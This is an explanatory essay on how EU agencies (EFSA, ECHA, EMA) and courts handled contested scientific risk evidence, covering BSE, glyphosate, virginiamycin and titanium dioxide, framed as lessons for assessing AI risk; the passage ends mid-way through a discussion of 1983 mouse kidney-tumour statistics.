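# How European scientific agencies handled contested risk evidence, and what this implies for AI risk assessment

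## How a European scientific opinion becomes a decision

In the European Union, permanent scientific agencies judge how dangerous products and substances are, and political bodies make most decisions about what to permit. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) covers food and pesticides, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) covers chemicals, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) covers medicines. An agency usually gives its judgment as a scientific opinion, a formal written reply to a question from outside the agency. The European Commission, the Union's executive, then acts on the opinion, in most cases after a vote by member state governments.

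Some disputes have severely tested this arrangement. Expert bodies reached opposite conclusions on whether the weedkiller glyphosate can cause cancer, and EFSA had to assess neonicotinoids, insecticides that can harm bees, while important data were missing. AI assessors now face a comparable difficulty when they disagree about whether a model could contribute to very large harm, such as a major cyberattack. The European agencies have two decades of experience with broadly similar disagreements.

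### Mad cow disease and the 2002 regulation

Until 1997 the scientists who advised the Commission on food safety sat on committees attached to its departments for industry and agriculture. Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle, discredited that arrangement. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans. Many consumers stopped buying beef, and the European Parliament opened an inquiry.

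The inquiry was most critical of the British government, which members accused of unreasonably influencing scientific committees, among other failings, European Sources Online reported. It was almost as critical of the Commission. According to European Sources Online's *Checking out the new EU team tasked with improving standards* (1997), the inquiry appeared to show that parts of the Commission cared more about propping up the beef market than about informing the public. In *A European Food and Public Health Authority* (1999), a review for the Commission, the scientists James, Kemper and Pascal wrote that consumers and parliamentarians saw the committees' place in the industry and agriculture departments as a sign that those sectors' interests came first.

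Parliament gave the Commission until the end of 1997 to reform or face a censure vote, which can force the whole Commission to resign. The Commission dissolved its main scientific committees, moved their work to the department for consumer protection and recruited new members by open competition. According to the Commission's short history of the reform, *The Scientific Steering Committee (SSC)*, more than 1,500 experts applied, and those who joined had to declare in writing any interests that might compromise their independence.

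The new committees still worked inside the European Commission, which used their advice to make policy. After another scare, over dioxin in the food chain, the Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed a separate food authority. David Byrne, the commissioner in charge, explained the principle in The Irish Times' *EU hopes safety body will clean up food industry*: "you must separate assessment from management, scientists from politicians". He thought the separation would make the advice more independent and keep the resulting legislation democratically accountable, and contrasted it with the US Food and Drug Administration, which does both jobs.

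James and colleagues had been less sure about separating scientific advice so sharply from decisions. They found that the existing committees heard almost nothing from people who knew which controls were practical or whether controls worked, and so could not give a realistic account of the risks consumers faced. They wanted a broader authority that would do its own policy analysis and have a role in crises, and they thought it unwise to limit the new body to advice.

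The legislators mostly took Byrne's side. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) set general principles of food law for all member states and founded EFSA as an independent source of scientific advice. Besides responding to BSE, the legislators wanted to address trade disputes in which member states blocked each other's products because their national assessments differed. They hoped that a shared scientific reference point would keep the common market from fragmenting. They also made a small concession to the worry about isolation by allowing Commission staff to attend the meetings of EFSA's scientific panels. Staff may clarify points if the panel invites them to, but they may not try to influence the discussion.

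### The three agencies

EFSA's remit covers most questions about food and animal feed, including additives, contaminants, genetically modified organisms and pesticides. The Commission, the Parliament and the member states can all ask it for an opinion, and it can also take up a question on its own initiative. Panels of outside scientists write most of its opinions, deciding by majority and recording dissents, though pesticides follow a separate procedure. EFSA cannot ban or approve anything itself, so the Commission and the member states make those decisions.

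The Union founded ECHA through the REACH regulation (1907/2006), which requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import. One of ECHA's expert bodies, the Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC), judges whether a substance should be classified as, for example, a carcinogen. A member state or a company normally proposes the classification, RAC gives an opinion, and the Commission writes the classification into law unless the Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects.

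A 1993 regulation created EMA, the oldest of the three agencies, as the European Agency for the Evaluation of Medicinal Products. The question it assesses usually comes from a company that wants to sell a medicine. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) recommends whether to authorise the medicine. The Commission then consults a committee of member states and issues the authorisation, which is valid throughout the Union. Because the Commission seldom departs from a CHMP recommendation, CHMP comes closer to making the decision itself than the scientific bodies of the other two agencies do.

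### Hazard, risk and precaution

Everyday speech treats hazard and risk as synonyms, but they have separate meanings in this system. Hazard is a thing's potential to cause harm, whatever the exposure. Risk is how likely and how severe the harm is under actual or expected exposure. A bottle of bleach is equally hazardous on a high locked shelf and on the floor beside a toddler, but the risk is much greater on the floor. Two competent bodies can therefore seem to disagree about the same chemical when one is describing its hazard and the other its risk.

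Risk assessment is the scientific judgement of how large a risk is. The European Union's regulation divides it into four steps: identifying the hazard, working out how the harm varies with the dose, estimating how much people take in, and combining these results into a statement of the risk. Risk management is the decision on what to permit, restrict or ban. Decision-makers must take the assessment into account but may also weigh factors such as costs, ethics, tradition and whether the rule is enforceable.

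Article 7 of the EU's General Food Law Regulation defines the precautionary principle. The principle applies only after an assessment of the available information has identified a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. Authorities may then adopt provisional measures while they wait for better information, but the article does not oblige them to. The measures must be proportionate, must restrict trade no more than the chosen level of protection requires, and must be reviewed within a reasonable time.

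### The path of one pesticide

Pesticides go through both EFSA and ECHA under a dedicated 2009 law. The Union approves the active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest or weed, and each member state then authorises or refuses the products that contain it.

Glyphosate, whose approval was due to expire at the end of 2022, illustrates the process. A group of manufacturers applied for renewal in December 2019, according to *Glyphosate*, EFSA's public account of the case, and submitted a dossier of studies and published literature in June 2020. The companies that want the approval are thus responsible for producing the evidence.

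Member states examine the dossier before the agencies do. The Commission usually appoints one state as rapporteur, and that state's experts write the first assessment for the others to review. For glyphosate, the Commission appointed France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly, and they delivered their draft in June 2021. Both agencies worked from this draft and opened it to public comment at the same time. The final version was about 11,000 pages long, while a typical one has fewer than 5,000.

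ECHA then assessed the hazard. In May 2022 RAC confirmed that glyphosate causes serious eye damage and is toxic to aquatic life, and concluded that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. This step can settle a case by itself, because under the 2009 law a substance that counts as a known or presumed human carcinogen loses its approval, with narrow exceptions, however small the risk in practice.

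EFSA assessed the risk through its pesticide peer review, in which its staff and experts from national authorities comment on the rapporteur's draft and meet to discuss the disputed points. EFSA started from RAC's hazard opinion, held the expert meetings in late 2022 and sent its conclusion to the Commission and the member states in July 2023. The Commission had extended the approval by a year because it would otherwise have lapsed before then.

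Once the scientists have given their opinion, the Commission drafts a legal act that approves the substance, approves it with conditions or refuses it. It then submits the draft to a standing committee with a representative from each member state. The committee approves the draft by qualified majority, which requires votes from at least 55 per cent of the states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the Union's population. Rejecting the draft requires the same majority against it.

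Often neither side reaches the required majority. An abstention does not count towards it, so Germany, France and Italy, which hold well over 40 per cent of the population, can stop a draft by abstaining together with any fourth state, even if the other 23 vote in favour. The committee has then delivered "no opinion". In matters of health, the Commission cannot adopt the draft at this point, but it can amend it or take it to an appeal committee, where more senior representatives of the same governments vote again. If the appeal committee also delivers no opinion, the Commission may adopt the draft on its own authority.

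Neither the standing committee in October 2023 nor the appeal committee in November produced a qualified majority for or against renewing glyphosate, so the decision fell to the Commission, which renewed the approval until 15 December 2033. Governments that don't want to be responsible for an unpopular decision can abstain and leave it to the Commission, which voters do not elect directly. The Commission then has good reason to rely on the agency's conclusion, because that is the main justification it has left.

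### How far the Commission may depart from an opinion

The Commission could legally have refused. The leading judgment on this freedom is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, issued in September 2002. The dispute began before EFSA existed.

For decades farmers had mixed low doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make livestock grow faster. One of these, virginiamycin, is in the same family as antibiotics that doctors use, or might come to need, against dangerous infections. Denmark banned it in feed, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The Commission consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, which answered in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify the ban. When Denmark produced a new study on live rats, the committee replied only that the study added nothing new.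 The Commission nevertheless proposed to ban virginiamycin and three other antibiotics across the Union. The committee of member states failed to reach a decision, so the proposal went to the Council, which adopted the ban in December 1998 (Paskalev 2012, *Taking Reasoning Seriously*). Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

The Court upheld the ban. It held, on democratic grounds, that scientific advisers inform a decision but do not make it: "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority." In the central passage, quoted in Segnana (2002), *The Precautionary Principle*, the Court required an institution that disregards an opinion to explain why by comparison with the opinion's findings. The explanation must meet a scientific standard at least as high as the opinion's.

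On procedure, the judges refused to treat the committee's one-line remark on the rat study as a scientific opinion, because it contained no reasoning. The member states' committee could not supply such an opinion either, because it was not independent and did not publish its analysis. The judges still upheld the ban because the institutions already had enough scientific material, including the earlier opinion and Pfizer's own comments, to judge the study themselves. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a companion case about another of the four antibiotics, the Court of First Instance added that the institutions may skip the competent committee only in exceptional circumstances.

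The Court was far more lenient on the substance. The political institutions choose the level of risk that society should not accept, and judges step in only against a manifest error or a misuse of power. But when the institutions disagreed with the scientists on a measure to protect human health, they had to base their disagreement on that aim alone, according to the Court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). *Pfizer* would therefore offer little support to a Commission that overrode a warning to spare an industry.

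### Value choices inside the science

Critics of the separation doubt that assessors can keep to facts. To set a safe daily intake, for instance, toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and divide it by 100, a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. Experiments inform those numbers, but how much margin people deserve is partly a moral question. The burden of proof raises the same problem, because when the studies are limited, someone has to decide whether to treat a substance as safe until shown harmful or harmful until shown safe.

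Paskalev argues that careful scientists, when in doubt, habitually presume that an effect does not exist and report what is at least probable, while a careful regulator may want to act on what is merely possible. Early in the history of BSE, for example, a British advisory group, the Southwood Working Party, stated that it was in uncharted waters, that the disease was not then known to be transmissible to humans, and that more research was necessary. Officials took this to mean that the probability was low. Paskalev concludes that a strict division between scientific advice and political decisions lets obscure experts settle in advance what politicians will later appear to decide.

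Defenders of the system usually reply that politicians can make the value choices beforehand. The Commission argued this in its 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which treated the degree of prudence in an assessment as part of "risk assessment policy", set before any particular assessment begins. Scientists would then apply a level of caution that they did not choose. Paskalev objects that in practice everyone seems to ignore this provision.

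The reply is stronger for some choices than for others. The factor of 100 is a published convention, and a parliament that thinks it too lax can argue for 1,000. For a new kind of harm there may be no convention, and the assessors must then decide during their work how much evidence is enough. Paskalev thinks *Pfizer* itself offers the better safeguard, since it lets the political institutions go back to the evidence and draw their own practical conclusion. But to answer an opinion at its own scientific level, the Commission needs expertise comparable to that of the agency it disagrees with, and the Union set up the agencies largely so that the Commission would not have to keep such expertise in its own departments.

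## Expert committees: who sits on them, how they decide and what courts check

The Commission can seldom match the scientific reasoning in an agency's opinion, so it matters a great deal who writes these opinions. EFSA's scientific panels are made up of scientists who applied to join. Member states nominate most members of RAC, ECHA's risk committee, and appoint most members of CHMP, EMA's medicines committee. EFSA's pesticide peer review has no standing members and is carried out by EFSA staff and experts sent by national authorities.

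The General Food Law Regulation, amended in 2019, governs EFSA's panels, and the 2009 pesticide law governs the peer review. The details for the other two bodies come mostly from ECHA's *Rules of Procedure for the Committee for Risk Assessment* (2021) and the European Medicines Agency's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024).

| | EFSA scientific panels | EFSA pesticide peer review | RAC (ECHA) | CHMP (EMA) |
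|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | Scientists answer an open call; EFSA's Management Board appoints | National authorities send experts; EFSA adds its own staff | Member states nominate; ECHA's Management Board appoints; RAC may co-opt up to five more | Each member state appoints one member; CHMP may co-opt up to five more |
| Size | EFSA's internal rules set it | No fixed membership | 41 members and 5 co-opted (September 2023) | 27 national members, up to 5 co-opted, a chair, and non-voting members from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |
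| Term | Five years, renewable | None | Three years, renewable | Three years, renewable |
| Rapporteur | A working group usually prepares the draft | One or more member states write the first assessment | One member, sometimes with a co-rapporteur | One member with an assessment team; a co-rapporteur for new medicines |
| Quorum | None in the regulation | None | Half of the voting members | Two thirds of the voting members |
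| Decision | Majority of the panel's members | No vote; EFSA adopts the conclusion | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority of voting members present | Consensus if possible, otherwise a majority of all voting members |
| Who may observe or speak | Commission staff; registered observers at some meetings | The company and the public comment in writing on the draft | Commission staff; admitted stakeholder organisations; some applicants | Commission staff; the company, on request; third parties with CHMP's agreement |
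| What the agency publishes | Opinions, minority opinions, minutes, declarations of interests | The conclusion, the comments and records of the expert discussions | Opinions, minority positions, minutes, declarations of interests | Opinions, the names and reasons of dissenters, declarations of interests |

### Who gets a seat

EFSA advertises the places on its panels. Its executive director draws up a list of suitable applicants, and the Management Board appoints members for their expertise and independence. The board also aims for a broad range of nationalities, but no government has the right to appoint a member.

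At ECHA, governments nominate candidates and the Management Board can appoint up to two from each country. RAC had 45 such members in June 2021, according to ECHA's *Appointment of Committee members* (2021), and 41 in September 2023, according to *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (2023) by ECHA officials Ryan and Rasenberg. Two members from each of the 27 states would make 54, so some governments were leaving seats empty. RAC can co-opt up to five non-voting members to fill gaps in its expertise. An ECHA employee chairs the committee.

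Every member state has one seat on the CHMP, whatever its population. The members come from the national medicines authorities, according to *Our Involvement in the CHMP* by the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German regulator for vaccines and biological medicines. Co-opted members also vote. The committee elects its own chair, who gives up the vote on taking office.

With one member per country, CHMP cannot have a specialist for every disease. It therefore consults scientific advisory groups, each with a core of specialists in one type of medicine or treatment, and can call in further experts for a particular case. CHMP appoints the specialists from names that its members or EMA put forward. The groups advise CHMP but do not take part in its vote.

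### How the committees reach an opinion

In both RAC and CHMP, one member acts as rapporteur and prepares the assessment for the others. For a new medicine, CHMP checks the rapporteur's work by appointing a co-rapporteur, who writes either a critique of the rapporteur's report or a complete second report. It may also add peer reviewers.

Both committees must first try for consensus, so their different voting thresholds matter only in disputed cases. If RAC has 40 voting members, 20 make a quorum and 11 of those 20 can adopt an opinion, just over a quarter of the membership. CHMP, with 32 voting members, needs 22 present or represented by proxy, and 17 must vote in favour however many attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

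RAC's quorum used to be 60 per cent. In 2019 ECHA proposed lowering it to 50 per cent, because plenary meetings risked becoming unmanageably long and low attendance might delay decisions. ECHA acknowledged that outsiders might think too few people were deciding, but did not expect this to be a problem in so large a committee.

If no position reaches the threshold, CHMP's opinion counts as negative. This is cautious for a new medicine, since a divided committee cannot recommend it. The same rule applies to proposals to suspend or withdraw a medicine already on sale, where it can work against caution because a divided committee leaves the product on the market.

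A dissenting member of either committee must give reasons in writing, and the agency publishes them. CHMP names dissenters in its opinion. RAC's minutes name members who take minority positions, but attribute other remarks to a member only if that member asks.

Outsiders have unequal access. Representatives of stakeholder organisations can sit in on RAC's meetings, although the chair may close a session. Observers can register for some EFSA panel meetings and ask questions at the end, according to a study for the European Parliament, *Independence and transparency policies of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)* (Vos, Volpato and Bellenghi, 2023). CHMP deliberates in private, but it must hear a company that asks to explain its case, unless public health requires urgent measures. It also tells the company which way the discussion is leaning before any formal vote. The company can ask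 CHMP to re-examine its opinion. CHMP then appoints a new rapporteur, who considers only the points the company has raised and uses only data available the first time. Patient groups and outside critics have no comparable right, though CHMP may invite them to a hearing or agree to their request for one.

### Why glyphosate did not go to an independent panel

EFSA's pesticides panel, whose members are independent, mostly develops assessment methods and answers general questions. Individual substances such as glyphosate go through the peer review instead, and EFSA itself writes the conclusion. The difference is easy to miss because EFSA publishes panel opinions and pesticide conclusions in the same journal under its own name.

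The participants in the peer review were thus not chosen by open competition, and they do not form a body that could vote or formally adopt a minority opinion, though critics and defenders of EFSA both tend to assume otherwise. A national expert who disagrees can have the disagreement recorded in the background documents, but the conclusion is EFSA's.

On the hazard side, the experts also came through governments. Ryan and Rasenberg described RAC's glyphosate assessment as the work of a large group from member states' scientific institutes and universities, which reached a clear consensus. No regular stage of a pesticide's assessment includes review by scientists who applied for their seats. A practical reason is that someone has to read dossiers of several thousand pages for hundreds of substances, and national authorities employ people to do it.

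### Should governments nominate the experts?

The best argument for nomination is probably that nominated experts have more support for the work. A CHMP rapporteur picks an assessment team and relies on the staff and resources of the national authorities. A university scientist who sits on a panel alongside a full-time job does not have that support. National regulators also know which controls work in practice, knowledge that James and colleagues found the Commission's old committees lacked. And a government whose own experts helped to reach a judgement has less reason to produce a rival assessment and close its market, one of the problems the 2002 regulation was meant to solve.

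Nomination can also put some distance between experts and industry. RAC's members may not work for a company or trade association with a stake in the committee's business, and consultants among them should give up relevant contracts. Career regulators meet such conditions more easily than many academics do. (The exclusion rules of all three agencies have a history of their own, which a later section covers.)

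The main objection to nomination is that it replaces one source of pressure with another. The rules forbid RAC and CHMP members to take instructions incompatible with their tasks, but a member is still paid by an authority whose minister may have a position on the matter. Vos and colleagues noted that EFSA's definition of a conflict of interest does not mention national interests or political pressure. They expected such problems to increase as national organisations do more of the preparatory work for EFSA's opinions. As a specific safeguard, RAC bars members from voting on a proposal submitted by their employer, even if they had no part in preparing it. No similar rule separates the expert stage from the political one, where the governments that nominate the members vote on the Commission's draft.

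A second objection is that RAC has little control over its mix of skills. An agency that recruits openly can look for the toxicologist or statistician it lacks, while RAC has to work with the people governments offer and can add only a few non-voting specialists. Sometimes governments offer nobody, and in October 2025 ECHA wrote to the member states to stress the importance of nominating candidates promptly (ECHA, 2025). The committee's workload was meanwhile growing. ECHA's *Background Paper* (2024) listed workplace exposure limits, batteries and materials in contact with drinking water among RAC's duties, besides classifications and restrictions.

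Legislators have so far kept both systems. In 2018 the Commission proposed that member states nominate candidates for EFSA's panels too, but the law that followed in 2019 kept the open call and asked governments only to encourage good scientists to apply. Negotiators working on a separate founding regulation for ECHA have also left its committees in place. In a compromise text, the Council of the European Union (2025) added a provision on conflicts of interest in nominating or appointing committee members and a reference to the committees' independence from ECHA's staff.

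Both sides argue mainly from how they expect people in such posts to behave. Either view is hard to test against results, because disputed opinions often depend on a technical step that any committee might have missed, whoever chose its members.

### Titanium dioxide: the 2017 opinion

That happened to RAC with titanium dioxide, a white pigment common in paint, plastics, cosmetics, toys and medicines. EU law sorts carcinogens into known (category 1A), presumed (1B) and suspected (2). In May 2016 ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, proposed classifying all forms of titanium dioxide as category 1B carcinogens by inhalation.

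The public consultation brought 514 comments, according to ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017). Five came from national authorities, 38 from individuals and the rest from organisations. Of the total, 132 referred to the submissions of three industry bodies. Industry unanimously opposed any classification. Four of the national authorities broadly agreed with France, and the fifth thought the evidence supported only category 2.

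The evidence came largely from rats. In a 1985 study by Lee and colleagues, rats of both sexes developed benign lung tumours after breathing very high concentrations of the dust. In a 1995 study by Heinrich and colleagues, female rats developed malignant ones after breathing much finer particles, 15 to 40 millionths of a millimetre across. Mice in the same study did not. The French proposal rated the Heinrich study as lower in quality, because the researchers had tested only females and varied the concentration during the experiment, but accepted its results as consistent with the others. Studies of exposed workers did not suggest a link with cancer, though all of them had methodological weaknesses.

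The likely mechanism was indirect. Lungs normally clear inhaled dust, but when too much accumulates, clearance breaks down, a state toxicologists call lung overload. The dust then causes lasting inflammation, and tumours can follow. Industry argued that overload tumours in rats were not relevant to people, while France replied that overload can also occur in workers who breathe a great deal of dust. Both sides needed to know how severe the overload in the Heinrich study had been. Beyond a certain point, the tumours might have been an effect of extreme dosing, and the study would provide little evidence about the pigment.

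RAC judged the overload acceptable and the study reliable. It adopted its opinion by consensus in September 2017, recommending category 2, one step below the French proposal. In October 2019 the Commission made this classification law by regulation, for powders in which at least 1 per cent of the material consists of particles no more than 10 micrometres across.

### The error in the density

The severity of overload depends on the volume that the particles take up in the lung, which researchers calculate by dividing the mass of the dust by its density. Four milligrams of solid titanium dioxide occupy about one cubic millimetre. But very fine particles stick together in loose clumps with gaps inside. If the clumps have half the density of the solid, the same four milligrams occupy about two cubic millimetres, and the overload is twice as severe.

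RAC had based its overload calculation on the density of separate, solid particles, even though it knew that fine particles clump. Its opinion mentions the clumping in its discussion of how the dust settles in the airways.

Manufacturers, importers and users of the pigment sued the Commission, with support from chemical and paint industry associations. ECHA, the Parliament, the Council and five member states supported the Commission (General Court of the European Union, *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission*, 2022). The General Court, which hears such cases first, annulled the classification in November 2022 on two grounds.

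The General Court's first ground for annulment concerned particle density. RAC had failed to take into account that the particles clump together, and that the clumps are less dense and fill a larger volume. Its finding that the overload was acceptable was therefore "implausible", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022). The Commission made the same manifest error by relying on RAC's opinion.

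The second ground concerned the meaning of hazard. By law, the Union can classify a substance as a carcinogen only if it has the intrinsic property of causing cancer. The General Court interpreted "intrinsic" to mean a property that the substance has in and of itself. Titanium dioxide appeared to cause tumours only as fine dust in quantities large enough to overload the lung, and RAC had called the hazard non-intrinsic in the classical sense. The case fits poorly with the usual definition of hazard as a potential for harm whatever the exposure, because titanium dioxide seems to have that potential only above a certain exposure.

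### Were the judges reviewing procedure or science?

As in *Pfizer*, EU courts may not replace the institutions' scientific judgement with their own, but they can annul a decision for a manifest error of assessment. An authority makes such an error if it fails to consider a relevant factor or reaches a conclusion that its evidence cannot plausibly support. France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, arguing among other things that the General Court had gone beyond this review and substituted its own scientific assessment for RAC's.

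Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose role was to propose a non-binding solution to the judges, agreed. "The courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists," she wrote in February 2025, in a passage the lawyer Kila (2025) quotes in *Titanium Dioxide*. In her view, RAC had known about the clumping and still chosen the standard density, and the General Court simply disagreed with that choice. She conceded that RAC's explanation was unclear, but thought this did not prove that RAC had failed to consider the facts. She would have allowed an annulment if RAC's choice had been "scientifically impossible". She also favoured a wider meaning of intrinsic property that would include hazards from a substance's form or physical state.

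The Court of Justice took a position between the two in August 2025. According to its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court exceeded its powers by deciding whether the density value was appropriate, because that question needed a scientific assessment. The Court of Justice still upheld the annulment because RAC had not taken all the relevant factors into account. In the paragraphs that Kila quotes, the Court required authorities to be able to show that they "actually exercised their discretion". It found nothing in RAC's opinion to show that RAC had weighed the clumping before choosing the standard value, and scientific uncertainty did not excuse this omission.

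The Advocate General was willing to infer from what RAC evidently knew that it had considered a point, whereas the Court wanted to find evidence of this in the written opinion. Kila, writing for an industry readership, argues that the Advocate General's approach would have reduced judicial review to a formality, and that hardly any litigant could prove a scientific impossibility. The criticism seems fair, although a stricter test also favours parties with the money to search a long opinion for a missing step.

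In an earlier dispute over the classification of a coal tar pitch, the Court described its review as purely procedural. It upheld the annulment because the Commission had not properly considered the proportions and chemical effects of the pitch's constituents, according to Lexgo's *The Court of Justice dismisses the appeal brought by the Commission*. Lawyers doubt that reviewing procedure can be so clearly separated from judging substance. The law firm Altius points out in *Titanium dioxide* that, to identify an error, a judge often has to engage with the same considerations that determine the right answer. The legal scholar Bailleux thinks the Court's distinctions reflect a reluctance to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

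They have a point. A court can find that RAC overlooked a relevant factor only if it first accepts that clumping is relevant, which is a scientific claim, though an easy one that follows from dividing mass by density. The distinction still matters in practice. On the General Court's reasoning, an opinion that relied on the standard density would fail because that density was wrong. On the Court of Justice's reasoning, RAC might have kept the standard density if it had discussed the clumping and given defensible reasons. The second approach leaves the scientific choice to RAC but requires it to give written reasons.

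None of this settles whether the dust causes cancer. A new proposal with a properly reasoned calculation could in principle lead to the same classification, but it would face the question of intrinsic properties. The Court of Justice left that question undecided because the first ground was enough to decide the case.

RAC reached its opinion by consensus, and no member filed a minority position that might have revealed the problem before the Commission adopted the opinion. *Pfizer* had required the institutions to give scientific reasons when they depart from their advisers, and in the neonicotinoid cases the judges mostly accepted the Commission's decision to act on incomplete data. The titanium dioxide rulings show that the Commission also takes a legal risk when it follows its advisers, because it must answer in court for any gap in their reasoning. To find such a gap beforehand, its officials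 would have to check the committee's calculations themselves.

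## Glyphosate: why expert bodies reached opposite conclusions, 2015 to 2017

Glyphosate was a harder case for the Commission than titanium dioxide. RAC's titanium dioxide opinion had one weak step that a court could point to. On glyphosate, two expert bodies reviewed much of the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions about cancer, and both could give reasons.

Glyphosate is the most widely used herbicide in the world. It blocks an enzyme that plants need but mammals don't have, and before 2015 regulators generally considered its toxicity to mammals low.

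### Three verdicts

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, convenes outside scientists to review the public evidence on a substance and place it in one of five groups: carcinogenic to humans (1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B), not classifiable (3) or probably not carcinogenic (4). The groups rank the strength of the evidence, so a substance in group 1 does not necessarily cause more cancers than one in group 2B.

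In March 2015, 17 scientists met in Lyon for eight days and placed glyphosate in group 2A. They found "limited" evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, in humans and "sufficient" evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals. They also found strong evidence that it can damage genetic material and cause oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells.

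EFSA was then well into its review of glyphosate's approval. Germany was the rapporteur, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) had written the draft. In April 2015 the Commission asked EFSA to consider IARC's findings. BfR wrote an addendum about them, which national experts discussed in a special teleconference. EFSA's *Conclusion on the peer review of the pesticide risk assessment* (2015), published that November, states that glyphosate is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans" and needs no cancer classification.

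RAC agreed with EFSA in March 2017, by consensus. According to ECHA's *Global 2000's report on glyphosate* (2017), a reply to an Austrian environmental group, the committee saw some indications of cancer, mainly in mice, but thought the evidence as a whole did not meet the legal criteria. RAC's verdict was not fully independent of EFSA's, because a German authority had submitted the proposal and BfR's toxicologists had evaluated the studies in it.

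### Hazard or risk?

Commentators often attributed the split to the bodies having asked different questions. The Lincoln Daily News, for instance, said that one body identified hazards while the other assessed risks.

EFSA's and RAC's findings on cancer, like IARC's, concern hazard, so they do not depend on how much glyphosate people eat. The difference between hazard and risk therefore does not explain the opposite conclusions. The EU also uses IARC's definitions in its criteria. In both systems, "limited" evidence in humans means that researchers have observed an association with cancer and a causal explanation is credible, but they cannot confidently rule out chance, bias or some other cause.

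*Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques et al., 2017), written by staff of EFSA and BfR, compares the IARC and EU classification systems and treats IARC's group 2A as the counterpart of the EU's category 1B. Of the 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed, 29 had equivalent classifications. Where the classifications differed, the EU's was more often stricter, so IARC was not generally the more alarmist body.

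The distinction between hazard and risk does help explain another verdict. In 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but thought it unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. This is compatible with IARC's finding, which concerns only hazard, whereas EFSA's finding conflicts with IARC's.

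### Which studies counted

IARC uses only evidence that is publicly available in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate. EFSA received the companies' full study reports, which outsiders could not read at the time. EFSA's animal evidence therefore included five valid long-term studies that IARC had not used, two in mice and three in rats.

Both IARC and EFSA used industry science, though, because nearly all the long-term animal studies came from manufacturers. IARC read some of these studies in summaries by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the joint expert meeting. It set aside others, described in an industry-sponsored review, because the review gave too little detail on matters such as survival, the choice of doses and the examination of tissue.

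In a 2016 commentary, *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, Portier, Armstrong and colleagues argued that the extra studies were not plainly negative. If so, those studies alone may not explain the disagreement. The commentary listed statistically significant upward trends in kidney tumours in two of the unpublished mouse studies, lymphomas in two, and haemangiosarcomas (cancers of the blood vessels) in one. EFSA had excluded one of the studies with a kidney trend because a virus had probably infected the mice. It knew of the trends in the other studies but did not think glyphosate had caused them.

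The two bodies also assessed different substances. IARC considered both glyphosate and the products farmers spray, while EFSA considered glyphosate alone. The products contain other ingredients, such as tallowamine, which helps the liquid spread over leaves. In an explanatory note, EFSA (2015) described tallowamine as more toxic than glyphosate in several respects and called for further work on whether the products damage genetic material.

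EFSA and IARC disagreed over genetic damage largely because they relied on different studies. EFSA counted 16 studies of body cells in living rodents. None of those that followed international test guidelines found damage, and in the two that did find it, mice were injected with nearly lethal doses. IARC also gave weight to studies of people exposed to commercial products. EFSA did not evaluate a number of these because nobody knew exactly what the products contained. Portier and colleagues objected that BfR had thereby left out evidence of chromosome damage in exposed people.

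The difference between glyphosate and the commercial products containing it cannot explain why the two bodies disagreed about animal tumours. Both judged the long-term animal studies of the products inadequate and relied on studies of glyphosate itself.

### The kidney tumours of 1983

One of those studies was a two-year experiment from 1983 on CD-1 laboratory mice. The researchers put glyphosate in the feed of 50 males and 50 females at each of three doses and kept an untreated control group of the same size. Pathologists found a few kidney tumours, which are rare in this strain, in the males. The EPA asked for more tissue sections and later convened a panel of pathologists, who re-read the slides in 1986. They reclassified three of the tumours as malignant and found one more in a control animal.

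| | Controls | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate in feed (parts per million) | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | 0 | 157 | 814 | 4,841 |
| Males with kidney tumours, first reading | 0 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Males with kidney tumours, 1986 re-reading | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Males alive at the end | 20 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

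A pairwise test compares only one dose group with the controls. In the re-reading, the high-dose group had three tumours and the controls had one, among 99 mice in total. If glyphosate had no effect and the four tumours had occurred at random among these mice, at least three would have been in the high-dose group about 32 per cent of the time. This probability is called the p-value, and scientists conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Even on the first reading, with no tumours among the controls, the p-value is about 0.125.

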